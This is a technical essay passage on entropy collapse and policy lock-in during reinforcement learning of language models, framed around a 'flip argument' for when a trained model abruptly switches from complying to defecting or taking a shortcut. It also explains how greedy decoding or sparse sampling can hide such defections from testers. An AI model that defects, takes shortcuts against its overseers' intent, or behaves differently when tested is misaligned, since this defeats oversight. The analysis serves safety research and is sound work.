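Algorithms like PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch of answers. They clip these updates to keep the policy from moving too far. With the usual setting of 0.2, they stop pushing a rewarded token once its probability has risen by 20%, or a penalised token once its probability has fallen by 20%.

According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the upper bound lowers entropy and the lower bound raises it. Arithmetic suggests why. A token with a probability of 90% can never hit the upper bound, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%, while a token at 1% hits it at 1.2%. The upper bound therefore mostly holds back rare tokens that led to good results. The lower bound keeps rare tokens that led to bad results from disappearing altogether. Park and colleagues show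 that the effect depends on pretrained models giving most of the probability to a few tokens, and does not hold for every possible policy.

They analysed training on random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are good, to separate the effect of clipping from that of learning. Clipping can still lower entropy in this case, and they report the effect across a broad set of model families. A policy can therefore become more deterministic without learning anything about the value of its actions, so low entropy alone doesn't show that a model has become a good maximiser.

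Developers can adjust the clipping bounds to control entropy. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps the lower bound at 0.2 but raises the upper one to 0.28. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* found that this kept entropy stable throughout training in its experiments. When Cui and colleagues raised the upper bound, entropy and accuracy improved at first, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined.

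Even the number format used in training can affect how random a model's outputs are. Many training programs round the model's log-probabilities to 16 bits before comparing the new policy with the old one. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proves that this rounding makes the computed ratio between the two policies too large on average. Rewarded tokens then hit the upper bound on this ratio too early and penalised tokens hit the lower bound too late, and both effects reduce entropy. Keeping the log-probabilities at full precision removes the bias. Two teams could therefore use what they believe is the same recipe and get models that differ in randomness.

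### Why a small KL penalty can still end in collapse

A policy trained with a KL penalty can still become nearly deterministic. As the formula for the KL-penalised optimum showed, the best policy under such a penalty gives some probability to every action that the reference model might take. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model settles on one kind of output, but a probability can be above zero and still be negligible. If the reference model is equally likely to take either of two actions, a value gap of 0.1 with β = 0.01 leaves the worse one with a probability of about 0.005%.

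Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a version of this for whole strategies. Once the reward gap is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best strategy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward objective itself pushes the policy towards collapse. The KL penalty only counteracts this, and works only with careful tuning.

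GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even when several answers earn equal rewards, the optimum itself tends to be concentrated if the penalty is weak. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 10% and another 0.1%, and all its other answers are wrong. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches 99% for the first answer and 1% for the second. Since both earn the same reward, no value of β changes their ratio of 100 to 1. A perfectly trained model would thus look collapsed even though the penalty was working correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a changed objective that covers all the high-reward answers, and report more diverse results without a loss of quality.

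A real model also cannot represent every possible policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this makes a small β riskier than the ideal formula suggests. If answers are simply right or wrong, the ideal policy for a very small β is the base model with its wrong answers removed, which keeps all the variety among the right ones. Suppose training can't reach that policy and has to choose between two others. Dymetman's toy example has five possible outputs, three of them correct:

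- One policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers just as the base model does.
- The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases.

Dymetman's figures imply that the varied policy scores better when β is above about 0.064. Below that, the concentrated policy scores better because its extra 5 percentage points of accuracy outweigh its greater distance from the base model. The toy example doesn't show how often real training faces such a choice.

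The β reported in a training recipe may not reflect the KL penalty's actual effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training programs estimate this penalty. In one variant, the penalty's average effect on the update is zero, even when β is 1. The form that GRPO made popular does affect the update, but not in the way the intended objective requires. Putting a paper's β into the softmax formula therefore isn't a reliable way to calculate the transition width.

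### Settings in published recipes

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Other settings that affect entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, main runs | 0 | Both clipping bounds at 0.2 |
| DAPO | 0 | Clipping bounds of 0.2 (lower) and 0.28 (upper) |
| Shah and colleagues | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 | New answers generated for every update |
| Luo and colleagues | 0 | Extra weight for rare, rewarded tokens when entropy is below a target |

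Zeros are common because the standard remedies have worked poorly on reasoning tasks. When Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other methods. A KL penalty also kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy. Wang, Shen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their small planning models.

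A bonus of 0.005 would still allow a very steep switch. In the earlier example of complying or defecting, with a smoothing strength of that size, most of the switch happened within about one percentage point of the chance of success. The comparison is rough, since GRPO rescales its rewards and applies the bonus to tokens rather than to decisions. Still, the bonuses developers can use without wrecking training seem far too small to make a transition gradual by themselves.

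Without a bonus or a penalty, the only randomness left comes from the base model. The softmax policy changed gradually because it was more random when two options were close in value, but the randomness left from the base model need not be greater there.

### What the average hides

The entropy figures in these studies are averages over tokens, most of which offer little choice. After "the square root of 16 is", hardly anything but "4" makes sense. Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, therefore apply their method only to the 20% of tokens in a response with the highest entropy, since keeping every token random would corrupt the text. These include the "forking" tokens, where the response can go in different directions. The method lets the remaining tokens become almost certain.

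The changes during training are just as uneven. In the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, Cui and colleagues found an average covariance of 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%. Interfering with just 0.01% to 0.1% of tokens changed the whole course of entropy.

Responses can still vary a good deal when the average entropy per token is low. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average of 0.02 nats per token has a total entropy of 20 nats, equal to about 29 coin flips spread over an otherwise fixed text. Even an average of 0.001, or 1 nat in total, is enough for the case described earlier, in which a model is undecided only about whether to comply.

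Total entropy is not conclusive either, because it combines different kinds of variety. Yu and colleagues separate uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, variety among wrong answers, variety among correct strategies, and variety in how the model words the same strategy. A model that gives the same right answer half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 100 wrong ones has an entropy of about 3.0. If training raises its accuracy to 99%, entropy falls to 0.1, even though the only change is that the model makes fewer mistakes.

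Yu and colleagues found signs of both harmless and harmful losses of entropy when they trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In all 12 trained models, entropy per token was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so making fewer mistakes should by itself lower the average. But every trained model they could test for variety of correct strategies had also lost some of it. The training objectives that kept the most entropy did not produce the best accuracy. The GTPO objective drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the two models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of the problems on a standard maths test. Yu and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so the ranking of the methods could easily change with repeated runs.

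Other evidence also suggests that strategies disappear. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Huang and colleagues prompted trained models and found that they could no longer use some of their earlier solution methods. Accuracy eventually dropped abruptly with all five training recipes they tested, including two that penalised moving away from a reference model. Cui and colleagues saw accuracy level off instead, so losing strategies doesn't always lead to a breakdown, at least not within 2,400 steps.

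Solution strategies are the closest thing in this literature to the decisions that matter for a behavioural flip, but they are not the same. Total entropy can be high even when a model's decision is nearly deterministic, because it also includes variation in wording. Suppose one model complies 99% of the time and defects 1% of the time, with ten equally likely wordings for each response. Its total entropy is 2.36 nats, almost all of it from the wording. A second model that complies or defects with equal probability, but uses one fixed wording for each, has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, even though its decision is much less deterministic.

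An entropy curve is therefore indirect evidence at best for premise 4 of the flip argument, that little randomness remains in the policy. Direct evidence would come from running the same scenario many times and counting how often the model makes each decision. A maths benchmark cannot provide this, because solving an equation by a different method is not a decision to comply or defect.

### Runs that keep their entropy

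Entropy collapse is common, but several newer methods prevent it. Cui and colleagues developed two, both aimed at the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to them. By the time entropy had levelled off in ordinary training, it was more than ten times as high with KL-Cov, though it may still have been low because the ordinary level was close to zero. Average accuracy was 2.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points higher for one with 32 billion.

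STARE, a method from Luo and colleagues, gives rare, rewarded tokens more weight when average entropy falls below a chosen target, and returns to ordinary GRPO once entropy recovers. It kept entropy within a target band for more than 5,000 steps with 7-billion-parameter models, and for more than 1,500 steps with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, on maths problems and on tasks where the model uses tools over several turns. Accuracy on two hard maths tests was 4 to 8% higher than with DAPO and other methods. These results are probably the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically make models nearly deterministic.

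Huang and colleagues try to preserve a variety of strategies rather than entropy. Another model generates several ways of solving each training problem, and an extra term in the objective keeps any one of them from crowding out the others. In their runs, accuracy stayed stable where the usual methods broke down. Their method comes closer to preserving variety in the trained model's decisions, though again only for maths, science and coding problems.

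Such methods can also fail. In one run by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* had lost its entropy by step 30, which led to a series of attempted repairs.

Still, developers now have a commercial reason to keep entropy high, because models that continue to explore often end up more capable. This weakens the earlier expectation that a developer who cares mainly about reward will remove as much randomness as possible. But the reason applies mainly during training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* found that accuracy depended on entropy over the whole run, and that differences in the last few steps hardly mattered. A developer could therefore keep a model exploring for most of its training and let it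 become nearly deterministic at the end, with little loss of accuracy.

### How far this applies to models in use

Cui, Luo, Yu and their colleagues worked with openly available models of at most 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on problems with checkable answers. Under these conditions, and without special measures to preserve entropy, the average token can fairly be called "nearly deterministic". The pattern is regular from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so larger models would plausibly behave similarly under the same training, but it provides little evidence about models trained differently.

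The training method is public for some larger systems. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, and Dymetman notes that the standard form of this algorithm includes a KL penalty. But the algorithm alone doesn't determine how random the finished model is, since the clipping bounds, number format and length of training can also affect this. None of these studies gives an entropy figure for the closed frontier models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those models could be nearly deterministic, or their developers could be using a method like STARE. The experiments on small open models are compatible with both.

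Outsiders can test how consistently a closed model makes the same decision without knowing how its developer trained it. If 300 independent runs of the same scenario all end in the same decision, the probability of any other decision is very likely below 1%. That result would apply only to the scenario and sampling settings tested, but the test would measure the decision directly, which the published entropy curves do not.

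## Whether a nearly deterministic policy follows a change in the best action

The flip argument assumes that when the best action changes, the policy changes with it (premise 3). Low entropy doesn't guarantee this, because a policy can have low entropy while choosing the worse action almost every time. A policy that complies 99.9999% of the time has the same entropy as one that takes the shortcut 99.9999% of the time, whichever action is better. If the better action changes, training has to move the policy to it, and the mathematics of policy gradients suggests that this is slow when the policy is nearly deterministic.

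### Probability times advantage

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule for how the probabilities of competing options change. The derivation assumes a policy that chooses once among several options, each with its own logit z and a fixed reward r. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps (gradient flow).

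Raising the logit of option i takes probability from all the other options in proportion to what they have. The average reward then changes at the rate p_i(r_i − average reward), where p_i is the option's probability. The part in brackets is its advantage, a_i, so each logit moves at speed p_i a_i. Since log(p_i/p_j) is just z_i − z_j, subtracting the two speeds gives:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

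The factor p_i is there because a policy learns from an option only as often as it tries that option. An option with an advantage of 0.9 and a probability of 1% gains 0.009 per unit of time, while one with an advantage of 0.1 and a probability of 50% gains 0.05.

An early lead therefore matters even between equally good options. Suppose options A and B both earn 1, option C earns 0, and the policy starts with 40% on A, 20% on B and 40% on C. A and B have the same advantage, but A's logit initially rises twice as fast. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has 88% and B has 11%, so a lead of two to one has become eight to one. The paper describes this growth as exponential, which is too strong for this example because the advantages shrink as C disappears, so the lead grows more and more slowly.

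GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the best policy under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at two to one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, find the same contrast in a mathematical model of how a language model picks a reasoning strategy. With a vanishingly small KL penalty, the trained policy keeps the base model's odds among the strategies that training supports, but with no penalty it collapses onto the valid strategies that had the highest probability at the start.

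*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also reports an experiment on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. An agent trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus found both destinations early on, but eventually went to the one with 35 paths almost every time.

A worse option can come to dominate in the same way, at least for a long time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward starts at 0.149, so by the rule above the logit of the best option initially rises at 0.0085 and that of the 0.9 option at 0.038. The policy moves towards the 0.9 option, and ordinary policy gradient needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. In this simple setting the policy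 is guaranteed to reach the best option eventually, but a run that stopped early would leave it choosing the 0.9 option almost every time.

When a policy is nearly deterministic, bad options help keep its favourite option in place. They pull the average reward below the favourite's reward, which gives the favourite a positive advantage. Because the policy almost always chooses the favourite, its update reflects nearly all of that advantage. In Mei and Osband's example, once the option with reward 0.9 dominates, the best option gains on it only if it is at least four times as likely as the option with reward 0.1. A shortcut that is slightly better than complying could therefore become less likely relative to compliance at first, because the policy still sometimes chooses clearly bad options.

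### How long a reversal takes

Suppose a policy has settled on complying, and a shortcut with probability q then becomes better by 0.1. The average reward is now 0.1q above the reward for complying. The shortcut has an advantage of 0.1(1 − q) and complying has an advantage of −0.1q, so the log-odds of the shortcut rise at the rate 0.2q(1 − q). In terms of probability:

dq/dt = 0.2 q²(1 − q)²

A small q slows learning in two ways. The policy seldom tries the option, so its logit rises slowly, and a given rise in the logit adds little to the option's probability. By integration, the time q takes to rise from e to 50% is 5 × [1/e − 1/(1 − e) + 2 log((1 − e)/e)], which is about 1/(0.2e) when e is small. One unit of time corresponds roughly to one update with a learning rate of 1, or 100 updates with a learning rate of 0.01.

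The natural policy gradient, an alternative method, corrects for the way softmax turns logits into probabilities. This removes the probability factor from the update rule, so the log-odds rise at a constant rate of 0.1 however rare the shortcut is.

| Starting probability of the shortcut | Time to 50%, plain gradient | Time to 50%, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 22 |
| 1% | 541 | 46 |
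| 0.1% | 5,064 | 69 |
| 0.0001% | about 5 million | 138 |

Under the plain gradient, the probability of taking the shortcut rises from 10% to 90% in about 133 units, wherever the policy started. In the one-in-a-million case, the policy barely changes for 5 million units and then switches within 133. A tester who runs rounds of 1,000 trials at regular intervals should expect no more than one shortcut per round until the last 5,000 units or so before the halfway point. Collapse can thus delay a flip and make it look sudden, even though the value gap has been the same throughout.

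Capability would probably keep growing during the wait. Suppose the value gap starts at zero and widens by 0.1 every million units. A policy that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of taking the shortcut would reach 50% after about 3.2 million units, when the shortcut is better by 0.32. It would go from 10% to 90% in about 42 units. Under the natural gradient, it would reach 50% when the gap was only about 0.002. Someone who calculated the crossing point and saw no change there might wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't respond to this incentive.

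An entropy bonus helps mainly by keeping the probability from falling so low. If the probability is already one in a million, a bonus with a smoothing strength of 0.05 shortens the wait from 5 million units to about 670,000, which is still long.

These figures describe an idealised policy with one logit per option. Real training uses optimisers that rescale small gradients, and a language model's parameters affect many decisions at once, so the figures aren't forecasts for real models. The slowness itself is well established, however. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, study policies that have become nearly certain of a poor action, for instance because the environment changed after training converged. They show that both the average update and its random variation shrink towards zero near certainty, so both are too small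 to move the policy away from the poor action quickly.

Learning can be much slower on longer tasks. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that on some tasks the number of updates needed grows at least exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the task, even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are.

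Several proposed fixes would make policies follow the best action more closely. Garg and colleagues change the update so that noise in the rewards keeps moving the logits, which lets a stuck policy drift until it takes a different action. Mei and Osband give less weight to updates from rare, harmful actions. In a limiting version of their method, the time to escape a wrong choice grows only logarithmically with the initial odds. Developers could adopt such methods just to improve performance, which would make premise 3 more plausible.

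Another fix, inverse probability scaling, would weaken the flip itself. It divides each option's reward by the probability of choosing that option, which cancels the factor p_i. The policy then converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. If the reward is 1.0 for complying and 1.1 for the shortcut, the policy takes the shortcut about 52% of the time, and a small change in either reward changes this only slightly.

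### When samples miss the better option

Gradient flow assumes that every option contributes to every update in proportion to its probability, but real training draws a limited number of samples. A group of 16 answers has about a 1 in 62,500 chance of containing a one-in-a-million option. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million answers. Even if every problem offered the same one-in-a-million shortcut, it would turn up only once or twice in the whole run.

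If the new best action does turn up in a sample, GRPO can reinforce it strongly, because the algorithm divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. If 15 answers earn the same reward and one earns more, that one has an advantage of about 3.9, whether its lead is 0.1 or 1. But with the usual clipping, the probability of an action that depends on one token would still rise only from 1 in a million to about 1.2 in a million.

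A group of answers produces no update if they are all wrong or all correct. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, show that a model can sometimes solve a problem even when every answer in the group is wrong. Qwen2.5 models tended to use one dominant strategy on a given problem. When all the answers in a group failed, drawing extra samples with the best alternative strategy solved more of the problems than drawing them with the dominant strategy or the model's default behaviour. The models could already use the better strategy but rarely did so in ordinary sampling.

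Training on other problems can get around this bottleneck. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, when training changes the odds of a strategy on some problems, its odds on a new problem also change, by an amount that depends on how much the problems have in common. Suppose training raises the odds of a shortcut tenfold on each of six unrelated problems, and a new scenario shares all the relevant features of all six. The odds of the shortcut in the new scenario then rise a millionfold, which would raise its probability from one in a million to about 50%, even though the policy never tried it there. How much real problems overlap in this way is an empirical question.

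### Lock-in and switching in trained language models

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a language model settling on the worse option. The team built small models from scratch, so they knew exactly which styles of solution the pretraining data contained, and then trained the models on school maths problems with reinforcement learning. The models quickly converged on one style, which was usually, but not always, the most accurate.

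In one run, a model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in a style called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in one called TinyGSM. During the first pass over the training problems, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM, the more accurate style. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The new model began with a similar mix of answers, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and its accuracy fell.

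The rarer style won in the first run, so the style that starts out more common doesn't always win. In the second run, the policy became nearly deterministic while moving away from the better option. In a model pretrained on three styles, raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some answers in a less favoured style and had little effect on final accuracy.

Reinforcement learning can quickly teach a model to pick the right option when the model already tries each option often. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve two kinds of arithmetic problem. Working forwards through the steps suits problems that ask for a result, and working backwards suits problems that ask for an unknown starting number. Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model had seen both methods equally often and chose between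 them at random. Reinforcement learning soon taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Versions that had seen only one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards).

This fits the reversal formula, in which the waiting time is zero for a policy that starts at 50/50 and very long for a policy that starts near zero. How often the model would choose a harmful option before reinforcement learning begins determines whether that option behaves like the second method in the mixed model or like the missing method in the others.

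However, rarity in a test doesn't show that an option is missing. Cheng and colleagues compared a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on maths, taking 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of solution methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the general loss of variety. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search.

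Some of these methods may have been rare in the base model. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Others might be new combinations of familiar steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, but *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can build higher-level strategies from elementary steps and short chains of steps that the model learned in pretraining. Without enough of these chains in the pretraining data, the strategies did not reliably appear.

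Options that training has suppressed can also come back. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learned a new style of answer from examples before reinforcement learning, but its earlier style re-emerged after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree in language models, and it probably depends more on how rare an option has become than on the policy's average entropy.

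Model size can change which type of answer reinforcement learning favours. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same data, reinforcement learning led the smaller model to TinyGSM-style code and the larger one to solutions in ordinary language. At the start, the larger model had used ordinary language least often, and its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate. The finished models differ sharply along the generation axis, although neither switched from code to ordinary language during training. Either model might have been stuck with its format had training continued.

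### Randomness also smooths the training objective

In the cases so far, a small shift toward the better option always increased the expected reward, even if only very slightly. Some changes of plan, however, require the policy to get worse before it can improve.

Suppose a policy chooses between complying and defecting at two steps, and defects with probability q at each. Complying twice gives a reward of 1, defecting twice gives 1.1, and doing one of each gives 0. The average reward is (1 − q)² + 1.1q², which falls from 1 at q = 0 to about 0.52 at q = 0.48, then rises to 1.1 at q = 1. If the policy starts at q = 0.01, the exact gradient moves it back towards complying, so training for longer would not lead it to defect.

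A language model can make its second choice depend on its first, which makes the valley easier to avoid. Defecting at the first step then earns more reward on average if the model would carry on defecting with a probability above 91%. But the model rarely defects at the first step, and it can learn to carry on only from the attempts in which it does.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found such a valley in a five-by-five grid with a larger reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. About 25% of random starting points led to the smaller reward, even though they used exact gradients, which ruled out unlucky sampling as the cause. The nearly deterministic policies for the two rewards lay on flat ground with a sharp valley between them. An entropy bonus that faded out during training connected the two policies, and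 no run ended at the smaller reward.

This smoothing affects how the average reward varies with the policy's parameters, and so whether training can get from one policy to another. In the softmax formula, by contrast, randomness makes the best policy itself change gradually as values change. Removing randomness therefore makes the best policy change more abruptly when the best action changes, but it can also prevent training from reaching the new policy.

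More randomness isn't always better for training. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) show that, for robots whose actions vary continuously, adding noise to the actions smooths the objective the way heat spreads through a material. Too little noise leaves the objective jagged, and too much can flatten a narrow peak until the best policy disappears. They found that both extremes led to failure in a task where a one-legged robot has to stand. Ahmed and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of randomness depended on the environment.

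### Agents that act greedily on learned values

Lock-in is typical of methods that adjust action probabilities directly. Other reinforcement learning agents learn to estimate each action's value and take the action with the highest estimate. They have almost the opposite problem, because a tiny change in the estimates can change the action.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the highest-valued action changes in agents that learn to play Atari games. After a single update, it had changed in about 10% of all situations. The rate was still about 5% late in training, even when the agent's score no longer changed. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of situations, and the median guess was 1,000. At 10% per update, an agent would change its highest-valued action in each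 situation about a million times over 10 million updates.

Most of these changes were switches between actions with different effects. The main causes seem to be small gaps between action values and the use of deep neural networks. Churn fell when the researchers used a method that widens the gaps, and fell sharply when they limited learning to a linear function. An update meant for one situation also shifts the network's estimates in others, and where two actions have nearly equal values, a small shift can reverse their order.

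Churn can even help agents explore. Many of the agents learned well after the researchers turned off their deliberate random actions, because the changing estimates kept them trying different things. When the researchers also removed most of the churn, performance often collapsed. An agent with churn can be deterministic at every moment and still explore during training, so a lack of randomness alone does not cause lock-in.

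Older research found that greedy agents may never settle on one policy. Suppose complying is worth 1 and a shortcut is worth 1.5 − q, where q is how often the policy takes the shortcut, perhaps because frequent use attracts inspections. An agent that never takes the shortcut values it at 1.5 and switches to it completely. The shortcut's value then drops to 0.5, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats.

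A softmax policy can settle at q = 0.5, where the two options have equal value. If it recalculates its probabilities from the latest values each time, it settles there when the smoothing strength is above 0.25. Below that, it overreacts to each change and keeps oscillating.

Wagner, in *Optimistic policy iteration and natural actor-critic*, discusses the same pattern in agents with approximate value estimates. A greedy policy is a discontinuous function of its parameters, which can make learning oscillate endlessly. Earlier proofs had shown that such methods converge if the policy is random enough, though how much randomness they need depends on the problem. Wagner adds that a low smoothing strength is equivalent to taking long steps, so the oscillation is repeated overshooting of the target. But for a broad class of these methods, Wagner proves that a policy with any smoothing can't converge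 to an optimal policy unless choosing uniformly at random is optimal.

Language models trained with PPO or GRPO mostly resemble the learners that get locked in. They store probabilities instead of picking the highest value from a table. A policy that complies 99.99% of the time has log-odds of 9.2, so shifting them by 0.02 makes practically no difference. If a greedy agent valued complying at 1.00 and a shortcut at 0.99, a shift of 0.02 in the values towards the shortcut would reverse its choice.

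The distinction is not absolute, because language models are also deep networks, and updating them on some situations changes their behaviour in others. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in policy-based methods as well. With PPO, churn could move the policy further than the algorithm's limits are meant to allow, because training enforces those limits only on the situations in the current batch. A language model's decisions could therefore change often during training where it is nearly undecided, but stay the same where it is nearly certain.

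### Changing course without retraining

The waiting times in the table apply to changes in a model's weights during training, not to changes in its input. A finished model might take a shortcut one time in a million when nothing in its prompt would make the shortcut work, but nine times in ten when the prompt lists a suitable tool.

For example, after training, the mixed model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues reliably worked forwards on one kind of puzzle and backwards on the other. When the kind of puzzle changed, the model switched methods at once, without further learning. Training had taught it a rule for choosing between the methods rather than a fixed preference for either.

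An instruction can have a similar effect. Cui, Long and colleagues identified seven candidate strategies in their base models' answers and could reliably bring out five of them by prompting. A short description of a strategy shifted the models' answers 88% as far as full worked examples did, while placebo instructions had almost no effect. So a model that nearly always uses one strategy by default can still switch to several others when given a one-sentence instruction.

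Training sometimes reduces this flexibility. When Cui, Long and colleagues repeated the test during reinforcement learning, the models had begun to use some strategies without being told to. Other strategies, which the models still did not use on their own, had become harder to bring out with an instruction. Lock-in can therefore make a model less responsive to some prompts that would once have changed its behaviour.

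A model that reasons in writing can also produce the decisive information itself, for example by working out that a new tool makes a shortcut safe. If it has learned to act on such conclusions, it can switch as soon as it reaches one, even if it never took that shortcut during training. A one-in-a-million probability of taking the shortcut on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do after that reasoning.

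## Remaining randomness and the sampling temperature in use

The same trained model can change course gradually or abruptly, depending on the sampling temperature T at which someone runs it.

### Temperature and the width of a transition

With two options, dividing the logits by T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. Suppose a model complies 99.9% of the time at T = 1, or odds of 999 to 1. At T = 2 the odds drop to their square root, about 32 to 1, and the rarer option comes up about 3% of the time. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the original odds, so the rarer option comes up about once in a million samples.

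The table applies this to the comply-or-defect example, where defecting becomes the better option once its chance of success, p, exceeds 0.5. The smoothing strength is 0.05, and the entries are probabilities of defecting.

| Chance of success p | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 0.6 | 88% | 98.2% | 99.97% | 100% |

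Doubling T doubles the transition width, from 0.11 to 0.22, and halving T halves it. The crossing point stays at p = 0.5, because odds of 1 to 1 remain 1 to 1 when raised to any power.

Changing the sampling temperature also leaves the midpoint unchanged in a policy trained with a KL penalty. In the earlier case, where the reference model defects one time in a million and β = 0.05, sampling at T = 2 doubles the width of the transition but keeps its midpoint at p = 0.845. Doubling β instead would have moved the midpoint out of reach.

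At T = 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. This turns even a model that kept a lot of entropy through training into an argmax policy. If the model would comply with a probability of 51% in a two-way choice, it always complies under greedy decoding, and at 49% it never does. Premise 4 of the flip argument, that little randomness remains, can therefore be true of a model in use even if it is false of the same model as trained.

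### When several tokens lead to the same behaviour

Temperature acts on tokens, and a behaviour can begin with many tokens. Suppose a model gives 40% probability to a token that starts it complying and 20% to each of three tokens that start it defecting. At T = 1 it defects 60% of the time. The two behaviours are equally likely at about T = 0.63, and at T = 0.5 it defects 43% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the 40% token, so the model complies every time.

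The crossing point can therefore move with temperature when one behaviour has more openings than the other. If defecting has three equally likely openings and complying has one, greedy decoding switches only when the total probability of defecting reaches 75%. With a smoothing strength of 0.05, this switch happens at p = 0.527. If defecting had a hundred openings, it would happen at about p = 0.615.

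A tester who uses greedy decoding to get repeatable results could thus see no defections from a model that defects in most ordinary runs. Greedy decoding can also make a model that usually complies defect in the test, if the model has many ways to begin complying and one especially likely way to begin defecting. The problem is larger for reasoning models, because greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, which may end in a decision that most of the model's other lines of reasoning would not reach.

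### Different words, same decision

Most of the variation that users notice is in wording. If a response has 1,000 tokens and the most likely token has a 99.9% probability at each step, only 37% of runs will consist entirely of the most likely tokens. Two runs will therefore usually differ somewhere, but the model might still comply in every run.

Questions with one right answer avoid the problem of wording, but current models still answer some of them inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and all five scored 100% when they needed at least one correct answer in four tries. When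 they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these last two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The strict measure counts both random and consistent errors as inconsistency. A model that sometimes answers incorrectly can fail the family, but so does a fully deterministic model that always gets one of the four variants wrong. The deterministic failure resembles variation along the input axis, where a slightly different prompt produces a different result from the same weights.

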